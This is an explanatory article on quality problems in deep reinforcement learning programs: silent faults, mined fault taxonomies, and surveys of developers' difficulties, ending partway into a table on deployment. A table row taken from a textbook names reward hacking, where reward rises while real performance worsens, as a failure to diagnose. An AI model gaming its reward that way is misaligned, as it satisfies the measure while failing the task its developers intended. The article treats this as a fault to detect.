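# Quality problems specific to deep reinforcement learning: the faults and their taxonomies

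## What reinforcement learning adds to a deep-learning program

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) does this with a neural network, which lets the agent work from large inputs such as the pixels of a screen. Researchers have used DRL for games, robotics and recommendation systems, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) has chapters on using it to train language models.

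DRL programs have most of the quality problems of other neural-network programs, and some of their own. The agent produces its own training data by acting, and it learns from a reward that someone had to write. Research on these problems covers faults, the difficulties that developers report, and code smells, which are patterns in working code that tend to cause trouble later.

### States, actions, rewards and values

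The theory describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. One such step, (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, written π, which gives each action a probability in every state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single game.

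The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, use the standard definition:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. With γ at 0.9, it counts for less than 0.003%, so γ can determine whether the agent has any incentive to pursue a distant goal.

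A value function estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given state. The Q-function, Q(s, a), does the same for a state and a first action. An agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy could simply pick the highest-valued action every time, and many algorithms therefore set out to learn one. They cannot look up the right answers, so they build them from their own estimates. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their network towards this one-step target:

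y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) if the episode goes on after the step

y = r if the episode ends there

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network's value estimate for the best action in the next state is 10. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the current estimate for the action taken is 9, training raises it. If the episode had ended at this step, the target would have been 1, but a program that failed to account for the ending would still train towards 10.9.

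### One pass through the training loop

Mnih and colleagues applied their algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network), to seven Atari games, with the screen as input.

1. The program feeds the current state to the Q-network, which outputs one value for each possible action. Usually the program takes the action with the highest value, but with probability ε (epsilon) it takes a random one, so that it also explores. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
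2. It sends the action to the environment, which returns the reward, the next state and a signal if the episode has ended.
3. It stores the transition in a replay buffer. In the Atari experiments this buffer held the most recent million frames.
4. It draws a random batch of old transitions from the buffer, 32 at a time. Consecutive frames look much alike, and random draws break up that correlation.
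5. It computes the target y for each transition in the batch. Later versions of DQN take the next-state value in y from a target network, a second copy of the Q-network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives the rule: the program copies the weights across every τ steps and leaves the target network alone in between.
6. It adjusts the Q-network by gradient descent to shrink the squared difference between y and Q(s, a).
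7. If the episode has ended, it resets the environment to a starting state. Otherwise it carries on from s′.

An episode terminates when the task is over and is truncated when a time limit cuts it off. The target y = r, which leaves out future reward, is right only for termination, because a truncated episode still had reward to come.

Most DRL programs have roughly the same parts, whatever the algorithm. Liu and David (2026), in *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks*, studied the code of 18 frameworks and repeatedly found an environment, an agent and a lifecycle manager. The agent consists of a function approximator (the network), a buffer and a learner. The lifecycle manager runs the loop and handles the ends of episodes.

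Policy-gradient methods train the policy directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Its network outputs probabilities for actions, and a value function serves only as a baseline for judging those actions. The program runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once. It then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the value function had predicted, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. It trains on the same batch several times before collecting fresh data with the new policy, so it needs no large store of old transitions. To keep the policy from changing too sharply, PPO computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and limits the objective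 so that pushing the ratio beyond set bounds, for example 0.8 and 1.2, brings no gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with these bounds and −0.39 without any such limit. Omitting the limit changes one line of the objective and does not stop the program from running.

### Faults, symptoms and silence

A fault is a mistake in code, design or settings that makes a program behave worse than intended. The symptom is what the developer sees, such as low reward or unstable training, and the root cause is the mistake that explains it. OpenAI (2017) described an example when it released its own version of DQN. The symptom was that the program played Seaquest, an underwater Atari game, badly. When the developers looked at the images that reached the network, they saw no fish. The root cause was that they had set the coefficients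 for green wrongly in the conversion from colour to greyscale, which made the fish vanish into the background.

The images still had the right size and format, so the fault was silent, meaning that it raised no error or warning. OpenAI also examined ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement-learning algorithms and found that six had contained subtle bugs, which other users had spotted and the code's authors had confirmed. The worst of them reported inflated scores. Ten programs is a small sample, but experienced practitioners describe the same pattern. According to Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, broken reinforcement-learning code "almost always fails silently". The code appears to run, but the agent never learns the task. In Achiam's experience, the usual causes are a wrong equation, the wrong distribution of data, or data sent to the wrong place.

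### Three kinds of fault and the deep-learning baseline

*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati et al., 2021) divides the faults of a DRL program into three kinds. General programming faults can occur in any software, for example a loop with the wrong stopping condition. Neural-network faults arise in building and training a network for any purpose. DRL-specific faults can occur only because the program does reinforcement learning, for example when it never resets the environment after an episode. The distinction between the last two kinds is not always clear. The paper classifies a wrong activation function on the output layer as DRL-specific because what the output should represent depends on the algorithm, but wrong activation functions also occur in networks that aren't used for reinforcement learning.

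A detailed catalogue of neural-network faults already existed. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) read 1,059 discussions and code changes from Stack Overflow and GitHub and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Excluding general programming faults, they found 375 instances of 92 types of fault, which they grouped into five top-level categories.

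| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Type, structure and layers of the network | Too many layers, or an unsuitable activation function |
| Tensors and inputs | Shape, type and format of the data arrays | A transposed array in place of the normal one |
| Training | Settings, loss function, optimiser, data quality, preprocessing, testing | A poor learning rate, or wrong labels |
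| GPU usage | Work with graphics processors | A reference to the wrong device |
| API | Calls to the deep-learning framework | A missing or misplaced call |

Training is the largest category. More than half of the 375 instances came from the interviews. Wrong array shapes were the most common problem on Stack Overflow and GitHub, while the leading complaints in the interviews included missing preprocessing, poorly structured networks and a shortage of training data, none of which appeared in the online material that Humbatova and colleagues read. They had expected online posts to focus more on problems in the code itself. Another 21 developers then checked the result in a survey. For 13 of the 15 groups of faults it asked about, at least half of the developers had encountered such faults.

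The catalogue is still a standard reference. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) took its list of possible fault types from the catalogue. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) used the catalogue to sort real faults for comparison with mutants, which are copies of a program with a deliberately added fault.

### Why the baseline does not carry over

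Training data faults were the most familiar to the surveyed developers. About 95% had run into them, and 78% of those said that finding and fixing them took a lot of effort. When Nikanjam and colleagues merged the deep-learning catalogue with their own, they removed everything related to training data, including preprocessing, because an agent collects its data by interacting with an environment. This probably removes too much, since the missing fish in Seaquest came from a preprocessing fault in a DRL program, and Humbatova and colleagues list wrong pixel encoding among the most frequent preprocessing faults.

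A DRL developer has no finished dataset to check before training, because the data depend on what the agent does. If the agent explores badly, it never sees parts of the environment during training, and Bouchoucha and colleagues point out that it will probably fail when it reaches them later.

The data also keep changing as the agent learns. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that rates moving left as its best action, so its new samples come mostly from the left-hand side. When its preference switches to the right, so do the samples. They warn that this feedback can trap the network in a poor solution or make its values diverge. The replay buffer reduces the effect by mixing old behaviour with new. The targets change too, because the program computes them from the network's own estimates, whereas the labels in supervised learning stay fixed. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*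 (2026) derives both kinds of drift mathematically for fitted Q-iteration, a relative of DQN, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes them in methods that, like PPO, train a policy and a value function together. A mistake in one update can therefore alter which data the agent collects afterwards, and the symptom may appear far from its cause.

Developers of ordinary networks watch the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and expect it to fall. In DRL, a falling loss is weak evidence of good behaviour. For example, if an agent has never received a reward and its network outputs zero for everything, its predictions match its targets perfectly, because those are also zero, but it has learned nothing. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same mismatch in trained controllers, where a small gap between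 prediction and target did not always go with a good policy. The problem is worse in policy-gradient methods. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a course for newcomers, explains that the loss stops tracking performance after the first gradient step on a batch, and that a program can drive it towards minus infinity while the policy collapses.

That leaves the return, which is what the developer cares about but is a noisy measure of progress. Small changes to the weights can lead the agent to quite different states, and Mnih and colleagues found that their reward curves made progress look unsteady. The network's average predicted value rose much more smoothly, but it is the network's own estimate, and standard DQN systematically overestimates values, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines runs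 in which the agent gets worse after its peak. A developer who keeps the last policy may therefore not be keeping the best one.

Results also vary between runs of the same code, because the outcome can depend heavily on the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. One developer surveyed by Nikanjam and colleagues complained that "performance may greatly vary from one seed to another", and Achiam recommends at least three seeds for every experiment, and ten or more for a thorough one. This variation can make faults harder to detect. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted data passing between environment and learner in four simulated tasks. When they altered no more than a tenth of the values, checking that return had improved by a minimum amount caught at most one faulty run in ten. Most of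 the policies from the missed runs still performed about as well as fault-free ones, at least on these fairly simple tasks.

A disappointing run may therefore come from a fault, badly chosen settings, or an unlucky seed. Achiam advises suspecting a fault first if the settings are close to published ones. OpenAI adds that a developer who starts by tuning may find settings that partly make up for an undiagnosed fault.

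## How the taxonomies of faults were built

To classify faults by root cause, researchers need faulty programs whose root causes are already known. They usually look on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and on GitHub, where developers share code and report problems with it. Two groups have built taxonomies of DRL faults from such material. Nikanjam and colleagues published one with 11 types of fault in 2021. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues built on it in *μPRL* (2024) and arrived at 48 types, which include only six of the original 11. The taxonomies differ largely because the two groups wanted to study different people's mistakes.

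### From 2,072 questions to 27 faults

One of the Stack Overflow posts came from a developer who had written a DQN agent for CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent's reward had stopped improving at a mediocre level. The developer marked as accepted an answer explaining that the agent never tried random actions. Nikanjam and colleagues recorded bad performance as the symptom and labelled the fault "missing exploration".

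They searched Stack Overflow using a general tag for reinforcement learning and the tags of four frameworks: OpenAI Gym, which provides environments, and Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce, which provide algorithms. This produced 2,072 questions, of which 329 had an accepted answer. They also collected issues, which are reports of problems, from the four frameworks' GitHub pages and kept the 432 closed ones, so as to study only solved problems. That left 761 items to read by hand. They discarded an item if:

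- it had nothing to do with fixing a bug;
- the bug was in the framework itself, not in a program that used it;
- it was a common programming error;
- they could not work out the root cause.

Two authors labelled the items, the others proposed changes and helped to group similar labels, and the whole team settled the remaining conflicts in a meeting. They found 47 problems that DRL users had reported, about 86% of them on Stack Overflow, and ended up with 27 labelled faults, so each of the 11 types is based on two or three examples on average. The last two columns of the table come from a survey of 19 people.

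| Category | Type of fault | What is wrong | Had met it | Called it major and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with the environment | Missing stepping | The program fails to move the environment on to its next state in time | 37% | 5% |
| | Missing terminal state | The program misses or misjudges the end of an episode | 58% | 5% |
| | Missing reset or close | The program does not properly restart or close the environment | 63% | 0% |
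| Exploring the environment | Missing exploration | The agent has no means of trying new actions | 89% | 63% |
| | Suboptimal exploration rate | The agent explores too much or too little, or the rate falls at the wrong speed | 89% | 42% |
| Updating networks | Wrong update rule | The rule for learning from new experience is wrong, or the learning rate is poor | 89% | 32% |
| | Suboptimal update frequency | The program updates a network, such as the target network, too often or too rarely | 84% | 37% |
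| | Wrong network update | The program updates the wrong network or leaves out an update | 84% | 37% |
| | Wrong gradients | The program calculates the direction of an update wrongly | 68% | 16% |
| Output layer | Wrong output | The network's output does not fit the environment or the algorithm | 47% | 5% |
| | Wrong activation | The last layer's activation function distorts the output | 58% | 0% |

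For the survey, Nikanjam and colleagues emailed 210 people who had contributed to reinforcement-learning projects or answered questions about the subject. Eight researchers and 11 developers took part, with a median of one to three years' experience in DRL. They said whether they had encountered each type of fault and, if so, whether it was minor or major and whether it took little or much effort to find and fix. Missing exploration stood out, with 12 of the 19 (63%) saying it was major and took much effort to find and fix. With so few respondents, one person's answer changes a figure by about five percentage points, so most of the smaller differences in the table mean little. Nikanjam and colleagues also recognised that giving respondents a ready-made list could steer their answers, and invited comments on what was missing.

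The faults could not have been sorted by symptom alone. Nikanjam and colleagues list the symptom and the recommended fix for 11 of the faulty programs. Seven of these simply performed badly, but they contained five different types of fault. The classification therefore depends heavily on the answers other programmers gave.

### A search aimed at users of ready-made algorithms

Thomas and colleagues thought that the 2021 taxonomy mainly described mistakes people make when they write a reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch. They wanted to study developers who apply a reliable implementation to an engineering problem. Two of the earlier frameworks were no longer much use for this, because Tensorforce was unmaintained and Keras-rl had not been updated since November 2019. OpenAI Gym was also unsuitable because it contains no learning algorithms. To find a replacement, they inspected 89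 papers from leading conferences. Most of the relevant papers used custom code. The most common framework was Stable-Baselines, a library of standard algorithms, which appeared in seven papers.

Thomas and colleagues searched GitHub for its current version, Stable-Baselines3, and found 27,413 files in 4,272 projects. They dropped projects with little activity or few users, which left 67, then removed tutorials and unrelated work, which left 43. From these they took issues with labels such as "bug" or "error", proposed changes to the code, and completed changes whose description contained the word "fix". They then picked 118 words related to reinforcement learning from a list of 14,921 frequent words and used these to select 1,120 items.

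They also searched Stack Overflow and the Stack Exchange sites for data science and artificial intelligence. They kept only posts with an accepted answer and excluded titles containing "how", "install" or "build", to avoid requests for instructions. Many of the remaining 4,710 posts were about older kinds of AI, such as path-finding algorithms. After removing most of these and every post without code, they had 1,667. The two sources together gave 2,787 items, more than three and a half times as many as in 2021.

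Five of the authors did the labelling, and a random pair of them read each item. Their software offered them the labels that colleagues had already created, and they had loaded the 2021 labels into it at the start. They measured how well the pairs agreed with Krippendorff's alpha, which suits a study in which each person labels only part of the data:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

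A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By Krippendorff's guidelines, researchers can rely on values above 0.800 and should reject data whose confidence interval falls below 0.667. The average was 0.546 before the labellers discussed their differences, so they disagreed a little less than half as often as chance would predict. It rose to 0.926 afterwards because each pair had met to resolve its conflicts, and the group voted on any that remained. The higher value shows that the team reached a consensus, but the 0.546 is a better guide to whether other researchers would independently choose the same labels. Nikanjam and colleagues give no comparable figure.

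The 48 types fall into eight categories:

| Category | Examples of faults |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Badly balanced reward; reward that comes too rarely; missing or needless rescaling; poor discount factor |
| Training process | Too little training; inputs on unsuitable scales; the same starting state in every episode |
| Inference (use after training) | Random actions from an agent that learned a fixed policy, or the reverse |
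| Environment setup | Wrong signals for the end of an episode; unsuitable set of actions; important information missing from the state |
| Replay buffer | Wrong size; too few examples of some tasks; samples too similar to each other |
| Network update | Target network updated at the wrong rate; wrong update rule |
| Environment exploration | No exploration; exploration that fades too fast; missing reset |
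| Regularisation | Poor entropy coefficient, a setting that controls how strongly training favours varied actions |

Some types are very specific, such as the three that concern AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, two programs for the board game Go that combine neural networks with a search through possible moves. Thomas and colleagues checked their result by looking for the same problems in conference papers and highly cited research, rather than with a survey. This method can confirm that a problem exists, but not that many developers run into it.

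### Six types in common

The types that carry over are missing exploration, missing reset or close, wrong update rule, wrong network update, suboptimal update frequency and suboptimal exploration rate. Thomas and colleagues renamed the last of these "suboptimal exploration decay", because it concerns how quickly exploration falls during training. The five that disappear are missing stepping, missing terminal state, wrong gradients, wrong output and wrong activation. Thomas and colleagues give five possible reasons for leaving a type out:

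- the fault affects only people who re-implement an algorithm;
- it is a general deep-learning fault;
- their own posts contain no evidence for it, for example because the post behind it only asks for instructions;
- it is a general coding error;
- the post behind it contains no code for a reinforcement-learning agent.

They do not match these reasons to particular types, although some pairings seem likely. For instance, someone who calls a library's training function never calculates gradients by hand, so wrong gradients would mostly affect people who write their own algorithm.

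The overlap is larger than six out of 11. The label "missing terminal state" is gone, but the new category for environment setup includes wrong end-of-episode signals and a missing check for whether the episode has ended. The selection also fits the 2021 survey fairly well. More than 80% of respondents had encountered five of the original types, and all five carried over. Respondents also called these five major and hard most often. Thomas and colleagues started with the old labels, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but they applied those labels to a much larger collection of posts.

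### Whether a bad reward counts as a fault

The taxonomies differ most in how they treat the reward. Thomas and colleagues make the reward function a top-level category. When Nikanjam and colleagues asked what their taxonomy lacked, three respondents mentioned how a task is defined, including its reward function and measures of success. One wrote of "problems related to defining reward systems for new environments for efficient learning". Nikanjam and colleagues set these remarks aside as "not directly related to faults in DRL programs".

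Both decisions make sense for the programmers in question. Someone who writes DQN from scratch and tries it on CartPole uses the reward that comes with the environment, so most of what can go wrong is in the algorithm. When programmers use a library to train a walking robot, the algorithm is already written, but they have to decide how much to reward speed and penalise vibration. The absence of reward faults from the 2021 taxonomy is not evidence that they are rare, and they should be included if a fault can be a mistake in design as well as in code.

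The shift towards library users also changes what the fault types describe. Many names in the newer taxonomy begin with "suboptimal", such as suboptimal discount factor and suboptimal replay buffer size. A reviewer can't recognise these faults from the code alone, because the right value depends on the task, but could often spot a missing reset without running the program.

### Borderline cases

DRL-specific faults are hard to separate from others. One example is a poor choice of learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights. Humbatova and colleagues treat this as an ordinary training fault that can affect any neural network. Nikanjam and colleagues include it under wrong update rule, which they class as DRL-specific, and Thomas and colleagues do much the same with a learning rate that falls too quickly. A poor learning rate does not fit Nikanjam and colleagues'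 definition of a DRL-specific fault, and when they merged their taxonomy with the deep-learning one, it appeared in both halves.

A wrong activation function on the output layer is not specific to DRL either. Nikanjam and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, on a network that should output reward values. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* describes the same mistake in a network trained on toxicity data, which predicted zero whenever the true value was negative because its output function cut off everything below zero. Both mistakes have the same kind of cause and the same remedy, so there is a good case for leaving this type of fault out of a DRL taxonomy, as Thomas and colleagues did.

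Both taxonomies include a missing reset, but Nikanjam and colleagues classify it as a fault in interacting with the environment, while Thomas and colleagues list it under exploration. One of the posts behind this fault contains a short program that plays the Atari game Breakout with random actions and never closes the environment. The program has no policy to train, so even this fault can occur without any learning. Thomas and colleagues also classify an unvarying starting state as a fault in the design of the function approximator (usually the neural network), although the environment sets the starting state.

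A program can also contain several faults at once. One post in the 2021 collection described an agent that explored too much and had an unsuitable activation function, but Nikanjam and colleagues list it only under the exploration rate. Programs with several faults seem to be common in ordinary deep learning. Of the nine real faulty programs from Stack Overflow that *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) used, seven combined two or more types of fault. Counts per category therefore depend partly on which fault the labeller considers the main one.

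### What posts leave out

Requiring an accepted answer gives researchers some assurance that the diagnosis is right, but it discards most of the material. Nikanjam and colleagues discarded 1,743 of their 2,072 questions because of this requirement. They read a random sample of 207 discarded questions to find out why they had no accepted answer, and 32% had a correct answer that the asker never marked as accepted. If the sample is representative, roughly 560 discarded questions had a correct answer, more than the 329 they kept. Not all of these would describe a fault, but the additional cases would have helped a study with only 27 faults.

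The filter probably also favours certain kinds of fault. A stranger can see from 40 lines of code that an agent never explores much more easily than that a simulator contains a subtle error or that a reward will cause trouble after a million steps, so questions about the harder faults are more likely to go unanswered. Even among the questions with an accepted answer, the median wait was about 13 hours. Nikanjam and colleagues compare this with under five hours for difficult deep-learning questions, and suggest that DRL is more complex and has fewer experts to help. Thomas and colleagues also kept only posts with code, which may have removed questions that described a reward in words.

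An accepted answer also doesn't prove that a post describes a real fault. Researchers have had great difficulty turning deep-learning posts into working test cases. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* started with a benchmark of 58 faulty programs and kept nine, after checking them against the original sources and trying to reproduce each fault. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* examined 305 faults from five benchmarks. Only 47 met all four of its conditions: the faulty code, the fix and the training data had to match the original source, and the data had to be realistic. After relaxing the conditions on data for one group of faults, the researchers tried to reproduce 90 and succeeded with 49.

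The people who built the benchmarks introduced many of these failures. In one case, the accepted answer identified a single mistyped line, and fixing it raised a digit classifier's accuracy from 10% to 95%. The benchmark's version of the fix also changed two activation functions and the batch size. But some posts are themselves poor evidence. One developer wanted to classify handwritten digits but posted code that trained the network on rows of ones and rows of zeros. Nobody has done a comparable check on the posts behind the two DRL taxonomies.

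Software also goes out of date quickly. Nikanjam and colleagues could test their fault-detection tool on only six of the 11 faulty programs whose symptoms they had listed, because the rest relied on other libraries or on functions that newer versions no longer supported. The 2024 taxonomy will become outdated too, because all its GitHub material comes from projects that use Stable-Baselines3. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed faults that occur with other frameworks.

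The most serious gap concerns faults that nobody notices, because a developer who believes a program works has no reason to ask for help. Gou and Lu list nine faults that raised no error. They found some in software libraries and their own code, and took others from other people's reports. They sort the faults by what was wrong: the reward, the action, the final observation, the end of an episode or the training log. In one library for training several agents, for example, an agent lost any reward it earned while its opponent was moving. Gou and Lu discovered many of the faults they found themselves by comparing two records of the same run or by running controlled comparisons. Most of the nine would also have been left out of the 2021 taxonomy because they were in the libraries, and Nikanjam and colleagues excluded bugs in the frameworks they studied.

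Interviews could fill some of these gaps, as they did for Humbatova and colleagues in ordinary deep learning. Some of their interviewees said that Stack Overflow does not reflect the difficulties developers face. Neither group that studied DRL used interviews to build its taxonomy.

### Taxonomies written from experience

Bista includes a taxonomy that does not come from mined posts at all. It fills a chapter of the 2026 textbook and draws on published research and on examples from drones and communication networks. The chapter sorts failures by the part of the project they come from, which may be the definition of the problem, the algorithm, the implementation or the evaluation. It asks the same questions about each failure: what the developer sees, what could cause it, how to test that explanation and what to change first. A table introduces seven of the failures:

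| Failure | Typical symptom | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Reward rises while real performance gets worse | Whether the reward has a loophole |
| Simulator bug | The policy does something that should be impossible | Whether a simple hand-written policy can do it too |
| Observation bug | Learning is unstable or does not happen | Whether every input has the right scale and position |
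| Action bug | The policy sticks to extreme actions or ignores some controls | Whether the environment carried out the action in the log |
| Terminal bug | Errors in the value function explode near the ends of episodes | Whether the targets leave out future reward after the end |
| Evaluation bug | The result disappears with more seeds | Whether the results include confidence intervals and paired tests |
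| Deployment drift | Tests on live data disagree with training results | Whether the live data have changed |

Several of these overlap with the mined taxonomies. The terminal bug is close to the missing terminal state in the 2021 taxonomy and the missing check in the 2024 one. But neither mined taxonomy has a category for bugs inside a simulator, faulty evaluation or changes after deployment. Bista's examples of simulator bugs include a network simulation that does not empty its queues between episodes and a simulator that moves every drone twice per step. Such faults may be rare on Stack Overflow because a developer would have to post a large part of the simulator before anyone could find them.

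The textbook also recommends that developers test the environment first, then check that the reward agrees with real performance, then look for mistakes in the implementation and the evaluation, and only then tune the algorithm. The mined taxonomies include no such procedure. But Bista does not count cases, so developers cannot learn from the chapter which failures are common. The examples also reflect one author's field.

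Other recent lists come from the training of language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) catalogues 17 failures and 37 pitfalls from practitioners' own training runs. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) names 16 types of fault in five families, derived from earlier research. Many of those types, such as a sudden drop in reward or a model that produces empty responses, are closer to symptoms than to root causes. This makes them easier to detect automatically but harder to compare with the types in the two mined taxonomies.

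*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) calls instead for a taxonomy organised around properties of the task and the learned model, such as how smoothly states change and how large the rewards are, so that developers could predict whether an algorithm suits their task. Such a taxonomy would include failures of correctly implemented algorithms.

A mined taxonomy can support more analysis when it draws on a larger collection of faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) grouped 385 faults in AI agents built from language models into 34 types, an average of about 11 per type. In its survey, 83.8% of respondents said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. It also classified symptoms and root causes separately and tested statistically which of them tend to occur with which faults. The 27 faults of Nikanjam and colleagues are too few for that kind of analysis.

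## What developers report as difficult

Choosing a reward can take a developer weeks, even when the code contains no mistakes. The fault taxonomies leave out most difficulties of this kind. Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023) studied these difficulties in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*. They define a "challenge" as anything that makes a development task hard, including technical complexity and a lack of expertise. By their count, Nikanjam and colleagues had excluded 305 of their 329 answered questions because those questions did not describe a fault.

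### Questions on Stack Overflow

Morovati and colleagues started with posts tagged for both deep learning and reinforcement learning. They added related tags from those posts and repeated the search until they found no new tags. Together, this and a keyword search returned 3,083 posts, of which 927 had an accepted answer. Four raters with DRL experience labelled the 927 posts, with two raters per post, and discarded 57 as irrelevant or too general. They derived 21 challenges from the remaining 870 posts and counted a post twice if it asked about two challenges.

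They sorted the posts into five categories:

- DRL issues (48.9% of posts) cover the theory, the design of a task, and the implementation of rewards, actions, states, environments, policy losses and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the discount factor.
- DRL libraries and frameworks (22.6%) cover installation, conflicting versions, missing documentation and the use of a library's functions.
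- Parallel processing (1.5%) covers graphics processors and programs that run on several processors or machines.
- Deep-learning issues and general programming issues share the remaining 27%.

Comprehension was the most common challenge, with 253 posts (28.6%), none of which reported a fault. One developer building a football game could not work out what the symbol Φ meant in the description of deep Q-learning. API usage, meaning calling a library's functions correctly, was second (14.8%). For example, a user of the RLlib library had trained a policy with PPO but could not find the network's weights. Design problems (11.2%) were requests for advice on setting up a whole task, such as a game of mini-golf.

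Some posts describe problems that would also fit a fault taxonomy. One developer reported that the loss kept growing and the agent did not learn. The accepted answer attributed both problems to the discount factor, which the developer had set to 1, so distant rewards counted as much as immediate ones. Morovati and colleagues list this under hyperparameters, while Thomas and colleagues have a fault type for a poor discount factor.

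### Often met, seldom asked about

Morovati and colleagues then surveyed developers who had contributed to DRL projects on GitHub. They collected 2,531 email addresses, and 65 people took part. Just over half were researchers, and 46% had more than three years' experience with DRL. Respondents said whether they had encountered each challenge and, if so, how severe it was and how much effort it took.

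| Challenge | Share of posts | Respondents who had met it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Less than 8% | 86% |
| Environment | 1.6% | 83% |
| Hyperparameters | Less than 8% | 80% |
| Design problem | 11.2% | 75% |
| Comprehension | 28.6% | 48% |
| Parallel processing (four challenges) | 1.5% in total | 45% on average |
| API usage | 14.8% | 38% |

Reward, hyperparameters, actions, states and policy losses together account for less than 8% of Stack Overflow posts. The environment is a rare subject there, although it was the second most common difficulty in the survey. Comprehension dominates the posts, but fewer than half of the survey respondents reported it.

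The two columns use different scales. The shares of the Stack Overflow labels add up to 100%, whereas a respondent can say yes to all 21 challenges. Anyone who builds a DRL program needs an environment and a reward, so most people with some experience will have had trouble with both at least once. Comparing the order of the challenges therefore makes more sense than comparing the percentages.

The order still differs a great deal between the posts and the survey, which Morovati and colleagues attribute to experience. They suggest that beginners ask what a formula means, while people who have worked with DRL for years know the basics and struggle with particular tasks. This is plausible, since more than four in five survey respondents had at least a year's experience. The posts also go back to 2009, while the survey took place in 2023.

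Part of the gap also comes from the labels. Morovati and colleagues put theoretical questions about rewards, states and actions under comprehension, which lowers the count for rewards. They put questions about installing or calling an environment library under libraries and frameworks. The tag for OpenAI Gym, the most popular environment library, appears on 208 posts, including 59% of the posts in the libraries and frameworks category. The 1.6% figure therefore understates how often people ask questions related to environments.

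Post counts are most useful to people who write documentation, because they show which explanations developers look for. They are a poor measure of how many developers have a problem, since one good answer can serve thousands of readers who never post. The survey is better for that purpose, but a developer could answer "yes" after having a problem once in five years or every week. People with strong views may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

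The survey also gives the most direct evidence of how serious the challenges are. More than 57% of respondents rated problems with reward, environment, hyperparameters and design as major or critical, and at least 63% said these took medium or high effort. For the other challenges, most respondents answered "minor" for severity and "low" for effort. Only people who had encountered a challenge could rate it, so the ratings come from experience, but fewer than 65 people rated each one.

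Morovati and colleagues tried a third source, the 100 most popular DRL projects on GitHub. They searched for the words "challenge", "difficult" and "complex", found 746 matches and read 254 of them. None of the code changes in the sample mentioned a DRL challenge, and the issues mostly came from users who wanted help running the software. Experienced developers apparently do not write down their difficulties in these projects.

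### How long an answer takes

Researchers often treat the time until an accepted answer as a sign of difficulty. Among the DRL issues, hyperparameter questions took the longest on average, followed by design problems. The waiting times are consistent with the survey on this point. Few people asked about hyperparameters, so a post count alone would make them look unimportant. Morovati and colleagues suggest that hyperparameter questions take longer because the person answering may have to try several versions of a program.

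Library questions about API usage and conflicting versions were among the slowest in their category to be answered, yet respondents said these problems took little effort. Morovati and colleagues acknowledge that an easy question can go unanswered for a long time if only someone with the same software or hardware can answer it. Questions about running a program on several processors took more than a year on average to be answered, but there were very few of them.

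Averages are also misleading because a few questions take extremely long to get an accepted answer. Most accepted answers came within ten days. In 16% of cases the asker supplied the answer, often after finding the solution elsewhere. About 70% of DRL questions have no accepted answer, so they have no waiting time. Waiting time therefore depends on how many people can and want to answer, as well as on the difficulty of the problem.

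### Difficulties in deployment

Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied how developers move a trained policy to the place where people will use it. They found 357 relevant posts: 152 about servers and cloud services, 91 about game engines, 69 about mobile and embedded devices, and 45 about web browsers. They sorted the posts into 31 challenges in 11 groups and surveyed 21 researchers and practitioners.

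Deployment seems harder than other DRL work. About 74% of deployment questions had no accepted answer, compared with 68% of a sample of other DRL questions. Among questions with an accepted answer, the median wait was 22.6 hours for deployment questions and 8.8 hours for the others. The table gives six of the 11 groups.

| Group | Share of posts | Average views per post | No accepted answer | Median wait (hours) | Respondents who had met it |
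|---|---|---|---|---|---|
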